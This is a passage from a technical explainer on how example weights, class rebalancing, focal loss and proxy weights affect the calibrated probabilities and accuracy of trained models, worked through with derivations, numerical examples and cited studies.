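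Value can also affect whether a person checks the model's answer. In the earlier example, a misread payment order cost $5,000 and a wrong answer about accounting history cost $20. If a human check costs $15 and catches every error, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 0.3% for a payment order and 75% for a history question. These are cost thresholds again, and applying them correctly requires accurate probabilities from the model.

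Weighting is also useful when the records show the result of only one action per case. For example, a doctor gives each patient one treatment, and nobody learns how the other would have worked. *One-Benefit Learning* (Zadrozny, 2005) proved that the right weight is then the benefit divided by the doctor's probability of choosing that treatment.

Suppose doctors give treatment A to 90 of 100 similar patients, with a benefit of 10 each, and treatment B to the other 10, with a benefit of 20 each. Weighted by benefit alone, A totals 900 and B 200, so the model learns to choose the worse treatment because it is common. Dividing each total by the share of patients who got that treatment, 0.9 or 0.1, gives 1,000 for A and 2,000 for B. In a simulation of marketing offers, the average benefit was 178 for the recorded choices, 206 for the best possible choices, and between 191 and 193 for classifiers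 trained with Zadrozny's weights. A fine-tuning set with a rating on each response has the same form, so weights equal to the ratings would also favor common answers.

The remaining argument for using value in training concerns models too limited to learn good probabilities everywhere. Dmochowski and colleagues show that moving the threshold then no longer gives the lowest cost, and they prefer weighting. In tests by Vanderschueren and colleagues, including costs in training helped only logistic regression, the least flexible of the three models, and raised its savings from 0.36 to at most 0.38.

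## When do weights change the probabilities a model learns?

In the screening example, a weight of 4 on ill patients led the model to report a 50% risk for a group in which 20% were ill. Weights change an ideal model's probabilities only if the average weight differs between the possible answers to the same question.

### The derivation

Among training examples with question x, a share p(y|x) have answer y, and the model gives that answer probability q(y|x). Each example has a weight w, and training minimizes the average of −w log q(y|x).

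Suppose the model can set its probabilities for each question separately, so that we can treat one question at a time. Group the question's examples by answer, and let m(x, y) be the average weight of those with answer y, which statisticians write as E[w | x, y]. The question's loss is then

−Σ_y p(y|x) m(x, y) log q(y|x)

The products p(y|x) m(x, y) need not add up to 1, so divide each by their sum, Z(x). The results add up to 1 and are never negative, so they form a probability distribution, r(y|x). The loss becomes

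Z(x) × [−Σ_y r(y|x) log q(y|x)]

The part in brackets is the ordinary log loss on data that follow r instead of p. Log loss is proper, so it is lowest when q equals r, and Z(x) does not depend on the model. The model therefore learns

q(y|x) = p(y|x) m(x, y) / Z(x)

The learned probability r of an answer y is proportional to its true probability p times its average weight. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for weighted fine-tuning of language models, where y is a whole response. The gap between r and p does not shrink with more data or better optimization, because both bring the model closer to r.

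A weight that depends only on the input multiplies both the numerator and Z(x), so it cancels and the model learns the true probabilities. Variation in the weights that is unrelated to the answer also leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only average weights.

A weight that depends on the answer does not cancel, so it changes the probability the model learns. Suppose a model can't distinguish between many questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 30% of them and "no" for 70%. Someone has rated the "no" items as harder, so their average weight is 3, while the average for the "yes" items is 1. In 100 such questions, the "yes" items have a total weight of 30 and the "no" items have a total weight of 210. The model therefore learns a probability of 30/240, or 0.125, for "yes". The table shows the effect of the same weights at other true probabilities.

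| True chance of "yes" | Learned chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |

The model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. When the true chance of "yes" is 0.3, it puts 87.5% on "no" but is right 70% of the time. When the true chance is 0.9, it puts 75% on "yes" but is right 90% of the time.

*StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should compress their record of past steps, proves that with two possible answers, weighting "yes" by w₁ and "no" by w₀ adds log(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds of "yes", log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, this divides the odds in every row of the table by 3, so 3 to 7 becomes 1 to 7. Questions with a higher true chance of "yes" therefore still get a higher learned chance. If one answer has k times the weight of the other, the largest possible error in the probability is (√k −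 1)/(√k + 1). That is 27 percentage points for a ratio of 3, and 82 points for the ratio of 99 that the rarity rule produces when 1% of cases are rare. The error is zero when the answer is certain, so the weights distort only the probabilities for questions that are truly uncertain.

Answer-dependent weights also change how much each prompt counts, because Z(x), the prompt's average weight, multiplies its whole loss. Shu and colleagues study weights that deliberately favor correct responses and grow exponentially with a reward. If such a scheme gives correct responses a weight of 7.4 and wrong ones a weight of 1, a prompt the model already gets right 80% of the time has an average weight of 6.1, while one it gets right 10% of the time has an average of 1.6. The easier prompt therefore counts nearly four times as much. Dividing each weight by its prompt's average removes this unintended effect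 without changing the preference for correct responses.

### What the model can tell apart

The derivation assumes that the model can use the whole prompt, but the trigram model in the first example could use only the words "out of". The weight of 3 was input-only because it depended only on the prompt. But among the examples whose prompts ended in "out of", every "her" had a weight of 3 and every "his" had a weight of 1. The weight was therefore answer-dependent for that model, which learned a probability of 75% for "her" when the true share was 50%.

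So x in the formula has to stand for the features the model can distinguish. A factual question has a single right answer, and a model with unlimited capacity and data would give that answer a probability of 1, which no positive weight would change. But Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, point out that a model trained on finite data can be uncertain even when the truth is fixed. They derive the effect of class weights from the model's uncertainty instead of from the true frequencies.

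Even a weight recorded once for each question can therefore distort a real model's probabilities. This happens if, among questions that look alike to the model, those with one answer have a higher average weight than those with another.

### How difficulty gives away the answer

Difficulty looks like a property of the question, but many ways of measuring it depend on the answer.

One example is a difficulty rating by someone who can see the answer. Koriat and Bjork (2005) describe an experiment in which people accurately predicted how hard an anagram would be for others after solving it themselves, but were much less accurate when they could see the solution. Tullis reports a related bias, the "curse of knowledge": people expect more others to know an answer when they know it themselves. If seeing the answer lowered every rating by the same proportion, the effect would cancel out. Koriat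 and Bjork argue that it affects some items more than others, so it probably does not cancel out.

Suppose raters mark a question as harder when its answer surprises them, and harder questions get three times the weight. If 10% of similar questions have the surprising answer, the model learns to give that answer a probability of 25% instead of 10%.

Solve rates depend on the answer whenever solvers favor one answer. People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in surveys. Solvers with this habit will fail more of the questions whose answer is "no". If they fail 30% of those and 10% of the "yes" questions, weights equal to the failure rate are three times as large for "no" questions, and the model again learns a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.3.

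Language models can lean the other way. The same paper reports that, across 37,975 question variations, models tended to answer "no" in English. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". It also warns that average accuracy can look good when a model is nearly always right on one answer and nearly always wrong on the other. If the solvers in the example were language models that failed 30% of the "yes" questions and 10% of the "no" questions, the learned probability of "yes" would be 0.56. The same data set could therefore push a model toward either answer, depending on the solvers.

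Length is a property of the solution, so weighting by length can change the probabilities a model learns. If half of the recorded solutions to a problem run to 200 tokens and half to 600, a model trained with weights proportional to length learns to write the long kind 75% of the time. Length can also correlate with the final answer. One counterexample can disprove a general claim, but proving it takes a full argument, so weighting by length favors the answer "true".

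A developer can avoid the leak by computing difficulty before anyone knows the answer. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that forecast future events, does this for questions with a fixed list of options. It computes difficulty from the systems' probabilities alone, by averaging them and measuring how evenly the average is spread over the options, from 0 for a confident consensus to 1 for a completely even spread.

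### Reversing the shift

If the average weights are known, one can divide them out and rescale:

p(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) / m(x, y)

In the example, "yes" gives 0.125/1 = 0.125 and "no" gives 0.875/3 = 0.292. The value for "yes" is 30% of the total, which is its true chance.

Caplin and colleagues tested the two-answer version on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% were labeled as pneumonia. They trained neural networks with the positive class weighted 1, 9 and 99 times as heavily as the negative class. At the highest weight, the formula turns a true risk of 2% into a reported 67%. Only equal weighting produced calibrated scores, but the scores at the other two weights closely matched the formula, and applying its inverse restored their calibration. The test was favorable because each image's score was an average over 80 networks, which reduces the overconfidence that a single network often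 shows.

The inverse works only if the developer knows the average weight for each answer to each kind of question, and if every answer has a weight above zero. Fine-tuning with proxy weights may not meet these conditions. If every example had its own weight, the developer has to estimate the averages, perhaps by training a second model to predict them. If an answer has a weight of zero, it is removed from the data and no formula can recover its probability.

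The model must also have reached the minimum of the weighted loss. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) derives the same inverse for small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, but notes that the inverse does not guarantee that a classifier fitted to finite data is calibrated, so it still chooses its thresholds on separate validation data.

For free text, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the ratio of two responses' probabilities does not depend on Z(x), so a developer who knows the average weight of each answer on a short list can correct those answers' probabilities relative to one another.

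### The forecaster's dilemma

Weather and economic forecasters met the same problem when they tried to judge forecasts mainly on extreme events. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that a proper score stops being proper when multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. The derivation above extends to any proper score. Averaging the weighted score over the true distribution equals, up to a constant factor, averaging the unweighted score over a distribution proportional to the true one times the weight. The average of a proper score is lowest when the forecast matches the distribution it is averaged over, so the best forecast is the distorted one. Switching to another proper loss therefore doesn't remove the distortion, and training with a weighted Brier score also gives 0.125 in the yes/no example.

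Scoring only the extreme cases amounts to giving all the others a weight of zero. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated the consequences with 10,000 cases. Each outcome varied around an average with a variance of 2/3, and the average changed from case to case. A perfect forecaster knew that average. A second forecaster knew only the overall distribution and always predicted 0. The third, an "extremist", knew the average and always added 2.5 to it. Lower is better throughout the table, and the top 5% are the cases with outcomes above 1.64.

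| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

Across all cases, the extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's. On the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller. Those outcomes average about 2.1, but they are extreme mostly by chance, so the perfect forecasts for them average only about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.2, which is slightly closer. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, just as the formula doesn't change the probabilities of answers that are already certain.

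Anyone who knows the selection rule can exploit it. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only on hours with at least 20 mm of rain. The best strategy is then to forecast the average rainfall among such hours every time, even on a dry day. If the agency instead selects hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm to include an hour that favors their system. If only the first system's forecasts determine the selection, its developers can avoid the comparison by keeping them just below 20 mm.

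Subtracting a difficulty estimate from a score avoids the problem created by multiplying the score by that estimate. Until March 2026, ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, ranked them by a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark subtracted an estimate of each question's difficulty, based on how all the forecasters did, then added back the average difficulty.

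Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3 and the other forecasters all say 0.2. Their Brier score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Multiplying a forecaster's own score by theirs would give "yes" 16 times the weight of "no", making 0.87 the best forecast. Subtracting their score instead leaves the best forecast at 0.3, because one forecaster can hardly influence the amount subtracted.

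### Weighted scores that stay proper

An outcome weight distorts the learned forecast because it changes the distribution of the data but isn't applied to the forecast being scored. Holzmann and Klar (2017) prove in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that applying the same weights to the forecast before scoring corrects this. In the weighted loss, log q(y) is replaced by the log of w(y)q(y) divided by the sum of w(y)q(y) over all outcomes. The loss is lowest when the weighted forecast matches the weighted true distribution. If all the weights are positive, this happens only when q is the true distribution.

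In the yes/no example, a reported probability of 0.3 would be converted to 0.125 for scoring. This matches the weighted data, so training would not push the model away from 0.3. In a neural network, the conversion means adding the logarithm of each answer's weight to that answer's raw score during training and leaving it out afterwards.

When some weights are zero, the converted score no longer determines all the probabilities. Suppose four answers have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and only the first two have any weight. The score then depends only on the ratio between the first two, so a forecast of 0.02 and 0.03 does as well as the truth. Diks and colleagues, who proposed this score under the name conditional likelihood, also proposed a censored version. When an unweighted answer occurs, the censored version scores the forecast by the total probability it gave to all unweighted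 answers. The best forecast then gives the first two answers their true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, but can split the remaining 0.5 between the other two in any way. The last column of the table above shows this score for outcomes over 1.64, where it ranks the three forecasters correctly again.

Another approach changes the weight given to different decision thresholds. Buja and colleagues showed that every proper loss is a mixture over these thresholds, and changing the mixture leaves the loss proper. Gneiting and Ranjan used this idea to weight the scoring of forecasts of a whole distribution, and Taggart extended it to forecasts of a single number. Taggart splits squared error into parts that cover different ranges, and forecasters still do best under each part by reporting the average they expect. In a constructed example, two systems had nearly the same overall error, but one was better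 above 10 and the other below 10.

Researchers disagree about whether such scores are worth using. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that the plain log score detected the worse forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did, and often better. Holzmann and Klar reply that those simulations did not compare forecasts whose faults lay mainly outside the region of interest. A weighted score helps in choosing a forecast that is good in that region and poor elsewhere. Similarly, in training, proper weighted losses make a difference only to a model that has to make errors somewhere.

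### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the log loss on an example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives the correct answer and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 2, an example at q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one at q = 0.2 gets 0.64. The weight therefore measures how difficult the example is for the model during training. Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017, and developers widely use it when one class is much rarer than the others.

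The formula for q does not apply directly to focal loss, because the weight changes with the model's output. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a model that minimizes focal loss ranks the answers to each question in the right order, so it picks the most likely one. They also proved that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0, so the model's probabilities are generally wrong.

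With two possible answers, the model is underconfident unless the true probabilities are 0, 0.5 or 1. With many answers, it is underconfident whenever its top probability is above 0.5, but it can be overconfident when the top probability is very low.

The true probabilities are recoverable. For each answer with output v, compute

h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

and divide by the sum of h over all the answers. Suppose γ = 2 and the model gives two answers 0.7 and 0.3. Then h is 2.92 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the true probability of the first is 2.92/3.22, or 0.91. The calculation needs no extra data and never changes which answer comes out on top.

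In practice, the transformation that corrects for focal loss works less reliably. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image classifiers of several sizes with focal loss, ten times for each setting. The transformation brought the probabilities closer to observed frequencies on photographs of house numbers, but moved them further away for standard networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of pictures in ten categories. Large networks trained on limited data tend to be overconfident. Focal loss produces underconfidence that can offset this, and correcting for focal loss alone removes the offset.

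The best γ for focal loss fits that explanation. On CIFAR-10, it was 0 for an 8-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer one, and it rose to 3 when the larger network was trained on only a tenth of the data. This may be why some researchers have reported that focal loss improves calibration. But plain log loss did better on most of 30 other data sets.

### Measurements on trained models

The most common answer-dependent weights balance a rare class against a common one, and many developers get the same effect by resampling the data. Random oversampling duplicates rare cases, random undersampling discards common ones, and SMOTE creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

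Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three on ten clinical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients. They retrained several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on the original data and on data balanced 1:1, then scored them on held-out patients with the original mix. Resampling did not improve the models' ranking of patients by risk. The typical change in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

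When predicting whether sepsis patients would survive their hospital stay, models had an AUC of 0.70 with or without resampling, but resampling raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25. Both results follow from the formula, because adding a constant to every patient's log-odds distorts the probabilities but doesn't change the order of the patients.

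The published figures can also be used to check the size of the shift, though Andersen and colleagues do not do this. Balancing the classes 1:1 should raise the log-odds of the rare outcome by the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare cases. Their calibration intercept measures this shift with the sign reversed, so it is near 0 for a calibrated model and negative for one that overstates risk.

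| Task and model | Rare outcome | Predicted intercept | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
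| Undiagnosed diabetes, gradient-boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient-boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The match is almost exact for logistic regression. It is looser for some of the flexible models, especially with oversampling, which moved the last model less than a third as far as predicted. A likely reason is that such models can fit the duplicated cases individually. Once a model gives a training example's correct label a probability near 1, extra weight on that example changes little. Some tasks in the study fit badly for less clear reasons. In a data set on low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, the intercept moved by about 0.9, compared with the 2.2 expected from the stated class ratio.

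The same reasoning helps explain a result that seems to contradict the formula. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on five public data sets, with between 1.9 and 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu repeated every test with ten random seeds. The table gives the average expected calibration error.

| Training | Expected calibration error |
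|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration on held-out data | 0.021 to 0.025 |

Class weights barely raised the error, and Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. But the random forests had no depth limit, so their trees could keep splitting until every leaf held a single class. Such a leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1 whatever the weights. The effect may therefore have been small mainly because of the forests, and class weights would probably shift the probabilities much further in a model that cannot fit every example.

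Undersampling raised the error most on the data set with a class ratio of 70 to 1, from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a control run on about 50 examples had an error of 0.397. But that control was also balanced 1:1, so it cannot separate the effect of a small training set from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone would raise the predicted risk for a case of average risk from 1.4% to 50%, which is enough to produce most of the error.

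Liu also tried to reverse the effect of SMOTE with the analytic correction for a changed class mix, which is another form of the inverse formula. With gradient-boosted trees, the calibration error did not change significantly, going from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, reduced the error to 0.026. Liu attributes the correction's failure to its assumption that only how common each class is changes, whereas SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like by adding synthetic cases.

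That is plausible, but the boosted trees were already poorly calibrated. Their error was 0.082 on the original data and SMOTE added less than 0.01, so even a perfect correction for the class mix would have left most of the error in place. Isotonic regression does not depend on the cause of the error, so it removed both the original error and the error SMOTE added.

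## When does a wrong weight change what a model gets right?

If a model can set its probabilities for each question separately, an input-only weight has no effect on the probabilities it learns, however good or bad the proxy is. Many real models are too limited to do this or have too few examples. Large networks can often fit all their training data exactly, and then weights lose most of their effect for a different reason.

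### When the model can fit every question

Suppose two groups of yes/no questions are equally common, and the true chance of "yes" is 0.9 in group A and 0.3 in group B. A model that can tell the groups apart, and has plenty of examples of both, predicts 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Tripling the weight on A changes neither prediction, because the model can fit one group without fitting the other less well.

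The weights still affect how quickly training reaches those answers and how much random variation in the sample matters. Both effects shrink with more data and longer training.

### When one answer has to serve two groups

Now suppose the model cannot tell A from B and must give one probability for both. The loss is then lowest at the weighted average of the true rates:

p = (w_A × 0.9 + w_B × 0.3) / (w_A + w_B)

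If a correct answer in A is worth three times as much as one in B, the right weights are 3 and 1. The table compares these weights with equal weights and with a proxy that reverses them. The loss in the third column counts each A question three times, whatever weights the model trained with. Regret is how much worse a model scores than the best model in its class, here the one at 0.75.

| Training weights, A to B | Shared probability | Loss under the true weights | Regret |
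|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (true values) | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.612 | 0.050 |
| 1 to 3 (reversed proxy) | 0.45 | 0.748 | 0.186 |

The reversed proxy has nearly four times the regret of no weights, and it also changes the model's answers. A model that picks the likelier answer will answer "yes" to every question if its predicted probability of "yes" is 0.75 or 0.60, and "no" to every question if it is 0.45. Switching from "yes" to "no" cuts its accuracy on A from 90% to 10% and raises its accuracy on B from 30% to 70%. If A questions count three times as much as B questions, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 25%.

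A proxy that gets the direction of the weighting right can help even if it greatly overstates the ratio. In this example, the true ratio is 3 to 1, and any ratio between 1 to 1 and about 17 to 1 has lower regret than equal weights.

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. According to Kimura and Hino, the classical results showed that importance weighting helps models with a fixed form, such as a straight line. They cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that more flexible models need the weights too if misspecified.

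### How wrong a proxy can be

Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, gives a general bound on the harm from wrong weights. It measures a proxy's error by the ratio of each proxy weight ŵ to the true weight w:

e = √(average of (1 − ŵ/w)²)

If e is below 1/2, then

regret under the true weights ≤ regret under the proxy weights + C × e²

The first term on the right measures how far training fell short of the best model for the proxy weights. The second is the extra regret from using the wrong weights. The constant C depends on how much the difference in loss between two models varies across examples.

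Small errors in the weights do very little harm because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so regret grows roughly with the square of the error. In the shared-probability example, using a proxy ratio of 3.3 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 gives a regret of about 0.0003. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 is twice as far off and gives about 0.0011, between three and four times as much.

Large errors can fall outside the bound. Suppose a proxy is three times the correct weight on 10% of the examples and correct on the rest. The average of (1 − 3)² over all examples is 0.4, so e is 0.63, above the limit. If the proxy were a third of the correct weight on those examples, e would be only 0.21.

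But multiplying all the weights by one constant does not change the best model, so a developer can choose the constant that makes e smallest before applying the theorem. Multiplying the first proxy by 2/3 makes its weights twice the true value on 10% of examples and two-thirds of it on the others, which lowers e to 0.45, just inside the limit. If a proxy is ten times too large on 10% of the examples, the best constant still leaves e at 0.82, and the theorem gives no bound.

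A proxy's correlation with value does not determine whether it meets the condition. Suppose 10% of questions are worth $1 each, but the proxy values them at $10. The other questions are worth anything from $10 to $1,000, and the proxy values them correctly. Its correlation with value is above 0.99, but its e is 0.82. In practice it would do little harm, because the overvalued questions have only about 0.2% of the total weight. The theorem treats errors on low-value and high-value questions alike, so a proxy that fails the condition may still be harmless. Equal weights, by contrast, have no correlation with value, but they meet the condition if the values are close enough together.

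Van der Laan also covers realizability, the case where the model can represent the true answer. If the weights also depend only on the input, the extra regret shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the weight error, a result he takes from Foster and Syrgkanis. An error of 0.2 would contribute a term proportional to 0.0016 instead of 0.04. This is because, as in the first example, the best model is the same under any positive weights, so a small error in them matters only in combination with the noise in a finite sample.

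The first term of the bound is easiest to control if the weights come from separate data, and Van der Laan recommends this split for neural networks. A failure rate recorded earlier from a fixed set of other models meets this requirement, but one measured on the model in training, using the same examples, does not.

### When there are few examples

Unequal weights also make a small data set behave like an even smaller one. A weighted average of independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

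effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 1,900 and their squares to 10,900. The effective sample size is 1,900²/10,900, or 331, so estimates are about 1.7 times as uncertain as with equal weights.

| Weight on 100 of the 1,000 examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3.16 (the square root of 10) | 779 |
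| 10 | 331 |
| 100 | 119 |

Weighting by the true values reduces precision but lets the developer train the model for the right objective, while weighting by a proxy unrelated to value reduces precision just as much without any benefit.

Kimura and Hino report that weights equal to the exact frequency ratio between use and training are unbiased but unstable in small samples. A common remedy, shown in the second row of the table, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. The resulting weights are steadier but biased. In the shared-probability example, taking square roots lowers the weight ratio from 3:1 to 1.7:1 and the answer from 0.75 to 0.68.

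A later method replaces each weight w with w / ((1 − λ) + λw), where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a weight of 10 becomes 1.8 and no weight can exceed 2. The effective sample size in the example rises to 951.

The formula for effective sample size assumes every example is equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, the right unequal weights increase precision. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity have variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance lowers this to 0.9, but weighting each by its variance raises it to 7.3.

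*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to classification by weighting each example by its margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers. A question whose more likely answer is right 95% of the time has a margin of 0.9, and one at 51% has a margin of 0.02. An example near 50% gives almost no information about which answer is more likely, yet ordinary training gives it the same weight as any other.

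Margin weights give a provably tighter limit on the extra errors in regions where the margin is large. The limit tightens by a factor equal to the margin threshold that defines the region divided by the smallest margin in the data. If the smallest margin is 0.02 and the region has margins above 0.5, the limit is 25 times tighter. Over the whole data set, the guarantee is at least as good as for ordinary training.

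The tests used artificial data with 20,000 training examples. In one test, half of the points belonged to a cluster whose labels were flipped 49% of the time. A linear classifier trained without weights mislabeled a noticeable number of points near its boundary. The same classifier trained with estimated margins as weights agreed almost everywhere with the best possible classifier. In a second test, where the models predicted a number, the weighted model did better on low-noise inputs, but its advantage disappeared as noisier inputs were included in the comparison.

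Zhang and colleagues point out that these weights favor easy cases, while difficulty weights favor hard ones. The two conflict most when questions are hard because their answers are close to 50/50 or their labels are noisy. If a question is hard for solvers but has a certain answer, its margin is large and both methods would give it a high weight. The theory assumes that the right classifier is in the model's class, so it does not cover models that have to compromise between groups.

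### When the network fits its training data exactly

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights could lose their effect in networks with enough capacity to fit every training example. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They used 17 weightings of the two classes, ranging from 256:1 in favor of one to 256:1 in favor of the other.

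Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. This effect faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images the network put in each class. Every network without regularization scored between 80% and 85% on the test images. On a typical image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, while 78% of networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks. Still, extreme weights changed the final labels no more than the random start did.

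These were class weights, which are answer-dependent, but the explanation for the fading applies to any fixed positive weight. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering log loss by becoming more confident. The loss on a well-fitted example is roughly e^(−m), where m is its log-odds on the correct answer. A weight of 256 multiplies that loss by 256, which is the same as lowering m by 5.5. That is a large change when the log-odds are small, but it hardly matters once they reach the hundreds. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss whatever their weights. Soudry and colleagues had already proved that a linear classifier trained this way ends up with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. The weights don't affect where that boundary lies.

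Byrd and Lipton also tested several ways the effect might survive:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect because it stops the network from becoming ever more confident. The size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, restored none of it.
- Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network fitted the wrong labels too.
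- Removing examples of one class did shift the predictions, and weighting the remaining ones to compensate did not shift them back.

The last result shows that copying or weighting an example, which have the same effect on the training objective, can differ from removing it. An example with a weight of 0.1 stays in the data, so the network can eventually fit it, while a weight of 0 removes it.

Their one test on text used BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The weights' effect also faded in this test, but the most extreme weightings took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

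Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theory for linear classifiers and a partial one for networks. If a linear classifier can separate the data, weights change only how fast it approaches the final boundary. Their upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Weights can therefore affect the classifier for a very long time, even though they don't change the final boundary.

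The limit is smallest when the weights are largest on the examples nearest the final boundary. Difficulty weights may therefore speed up training, which is a reason to use them that is unrelated to value. Xu and colleagues confirmed the speed-up on small artificial data sets, using a linear model and a network with five hidden units.

If no linear boundary separates the data, weights keep their effect permanently. Xu and colleagues split the data into a part the classifier can separate and a part it cannot, and show that the weights determine the solution on the second part. This result generalizes the shared-probability example. They also argue that early stopping and strong regularization preserve the effect of weights, though that effect may not help the model.

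*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training and to very wide neural networks. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared loss. Many settings of the parameters fit such data exactly, but each training step moves the parameters only along directions given by the training inputs, so training can reach only one of these exact fits from a given starting point. Weights change how far each step moves along those directions, but they don't change which exact fit training can reach.

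Zhai and colleagues prove that networks trained with and without weights make increasingly similar predictions as they get wider. They illustrate their result for linear models with a 784-parameter model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, training with fixed weights, and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worse-performing group all reached the same parameters.

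They also showed that weights matter in these models only if regularization keeps the training error clearly above zero. If training error falls below a small ε, the weighted model's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of √ε. In the digit test, all three methods still reached the same solution with a mild L2 penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different solutions, but none of them fitted the data.

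Zhai and colleagues' proofs assume very wide networks and training without early stopping. They acknowledge that weights can help on some easy tasks when training stops early, but they cite two large comparisons in which weighting methods rarely beat ordinary training on realistic data.

Some methods still affect a model that fits its training data exactly, because they change the target instead of multiplying the loss. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, divide each example's label by an adjustment number. With an adjustment of 0.05, the model has to output 20 on that example instead of 1, which moves the boundary away from it. In a simulation with 200 examples, 10 of them from a minority group, lowering the minority's adjustment reduced the error on the worse-off group until it reached 0.05, the minority's share of the data. Below that, the majority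 became the worse-off group. In general, there was a trade-off between accuracy on the worse-off group and average accuracy. These "importance weights" do not multiply a loss, so the results do not apply to the per-example weights that fine-tuning services offer.

### Retraining only the last layer

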